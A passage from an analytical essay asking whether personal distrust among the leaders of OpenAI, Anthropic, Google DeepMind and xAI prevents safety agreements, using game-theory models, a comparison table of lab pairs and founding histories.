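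Strangers would behave the same way only if the incentives left them no real choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms might either race or pace themselves at intermediate levels of danger, and in that range their leaders' personal history could easily influence what each firm expects of the other. Some leaders are also freer than others to act on a grudge. Musk is probably the freest, because he holds a large majority of SpaceX's votes.

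One leader can also make a difference alone. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve, but it is large for one person's decision.

Two labs have changed leaders, and neither change led to a publicly known safety agreement. But neither change is a good test, because Altman's absence in 2023 was very short and Hassabis was not the leader whom others distrusted.

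### Amodei and Hassabis compared with hostile pairs

If personal trust matters a great deal, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should have agreed on more than other pairs of labs. Amodei and Hassabis spoke together at Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected before AGI. When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei answered that an enforceable agreement with foreign adversaries was very hard to make. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, that would leave "competition between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out".

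Amodei's remark was friendly, but he didn't promise much. Hassabis was sitting beside him, and the condition was not met because the Trump administration was already allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Amodei also left out Altman and Musk, whose labs would have to join any useful limit. Anthropic and Google have not announced a limit of their own since then.

| Pair | Relations between leaders | Safety work by the pair alone | Business deals |
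|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Good | None publicly known | Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Bad | Tested each other's models in 2025, nearly signed a contract in 2026 | None of any size |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Hostile until spring 2026 | None publicly known | Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Old fear of Google, little personal hostility | None publicly known | OpenAI rents computing power from Google |
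| OpenAI and SpaceXAI | Worst of all | None publicly known | None; they are opponents in court |
| Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI | Old fear of Google, now milder | None publicly known | Google rents chips from SpaceX |

The pair on the best terms has done less public joint safety work than Anthropic and OpenAI, one of the most hostile pairs. This supports the view that something other than the leaders' feelings decides what labs do together. Anthropic and OpenAI have many former colleagues in common, and safety researchers organised their tests. But the pair with the worst relations has neither joint safety work nor a business deal, as the distrust argument would predict.

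Six pairs are too few to show whether distrust blocks agreements, and public agreements may be a poor measure of cooperation. Amodei said at Davos that he had talked to Hassabis many times, so the two may informally share the kind of warnings that Amodei and Altman would need a contract to exchange.

Google's stake in Anthropic complicates the comparison. According to court documents that The New York Times obtained in March 2025, Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, could own no more than 15 per cent, and had no voting rights or board seats. Later funding and Anthropic's stock-market listing have presumably changed the share, but a 14 per cent stake would have been worth about $178 billion on the day Anthropic listed.

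Google owns part of Anthropic and gains when Anthropic does, so its stake has the opposite effect to enmity. In the assurance game, a 14 per cent stake lowers the trust Google needs before it cooperates from 67 to 54 per cent. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so its threshold does not change. Friendship and part ownership together have not produced a public safety agreement between the two labs. If the labs had agreed on more than other pairs, it would have been impossible to tell whether friendship or money was the reason.

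Google's stake in Anthropic may even discourage an agreement between them. In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, and it didn't drop the request until March 2025. Google's lawyers might reasonably advise against any pact that made Google and Anthropic look like a single company.

### Distrust as the reason there are so many labs

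The remaining argument puts the damage in the past.

1. Without the quarrels, there would be fewer frontier labs.
2. More labs make a limit on pace harder to reach.
3. Distrust therefore did its main harm years ago, and a reconciliation now would not undo it.

Herbst (2026) defends a version of this argument in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*. He writes that the labs are more afraid than ever, that none can stop, and that the reason is "written into how each one was founded".

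OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab that owed its existence to distrust, since Altman and Musk both helped found it out of fear of Google. Altman was interested in AI anyway and might have backed some other project without that fear, but probably not a nonprofit rival to Google with those founders.

Anthropic might also not exist if Amodei had trusted Altman, though this is less certain, because he had other reasons to leave.

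xAI is the hardest to judge. Musk would have had less reason to start it if he had kept his place at OpenAI. But his wish for control may explain both the quarrel and the company, and after ChatGPT's success he could have built a competing lab inside Tesla anyway.

These histories also depend on one another. Amodei left OpenAI before starting Anthropic, and Musk resented OpenAI before starting xAI, so the fear of Google that led to OpenAI in 2015 may account for all three labs. Without them, other people might have started similar labs. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023, and a Chinese hedge-fund manager started DeepSeek the same year, neither because of a known feud. Their models have generally been somewhat behind the best American ones, but both companies show that an attractive market can produce new labs without a quarrel.

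Gan's model gives some support to the claim that more labs increase the risk of catastrophe. The risk rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five, because each added lab is another competitor to take the prize from. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, adding labs can make each one race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

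More racing does not necessarily make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's model, the best common rule is the same however many labs there are, so additional labs increase both the benefit of an agreement and the temptation to break it. Among cartels that formed, larger ones were no more likely to break up. So distrust probably added at least one major lab, but it is less certain that the extra competition is what now prevents an agreement.

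### Rivals exposing each other's failings

Some hostility might make AI safer, because a competitor has a reason to look for faults that a friend would overlook. Musk has said that competitors can keep each other honest. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised Musk's own company, xAI, for releasing Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". xAI published a report on the model's safety the next month. The criticism may have contributed to that, though xAI was also under wider pressure because Grok had just caused a scandal by praising Hitler.

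Musk's lawsuit is another example, because anyone deciding whether to trust him or Altman is now better informed.

But a hostile lab's warnings are less reliable, because it would raise some of them even if the model were safe. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. A neutral tester warns about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so its warnings are right 47 per cent of the time. A hostile rival warns about 90 per cent of dangerous models but also 60 per cent of safe ones, so its warnings are right only 14 per cent of the time, and regulators would soon learn to ignore them.

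Rivals can also expose only what they can see. Barak could tell that xAI had published no safety report, but he could not have seen a secret training run. Hostility probably makes secret activity harder to detect, since a lab will admit less if it expects a competitor to use any admission against it.

Ordinary rivalry already gives labs most of the motive to find one another's faults. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and each found real weaknesses in the other's.
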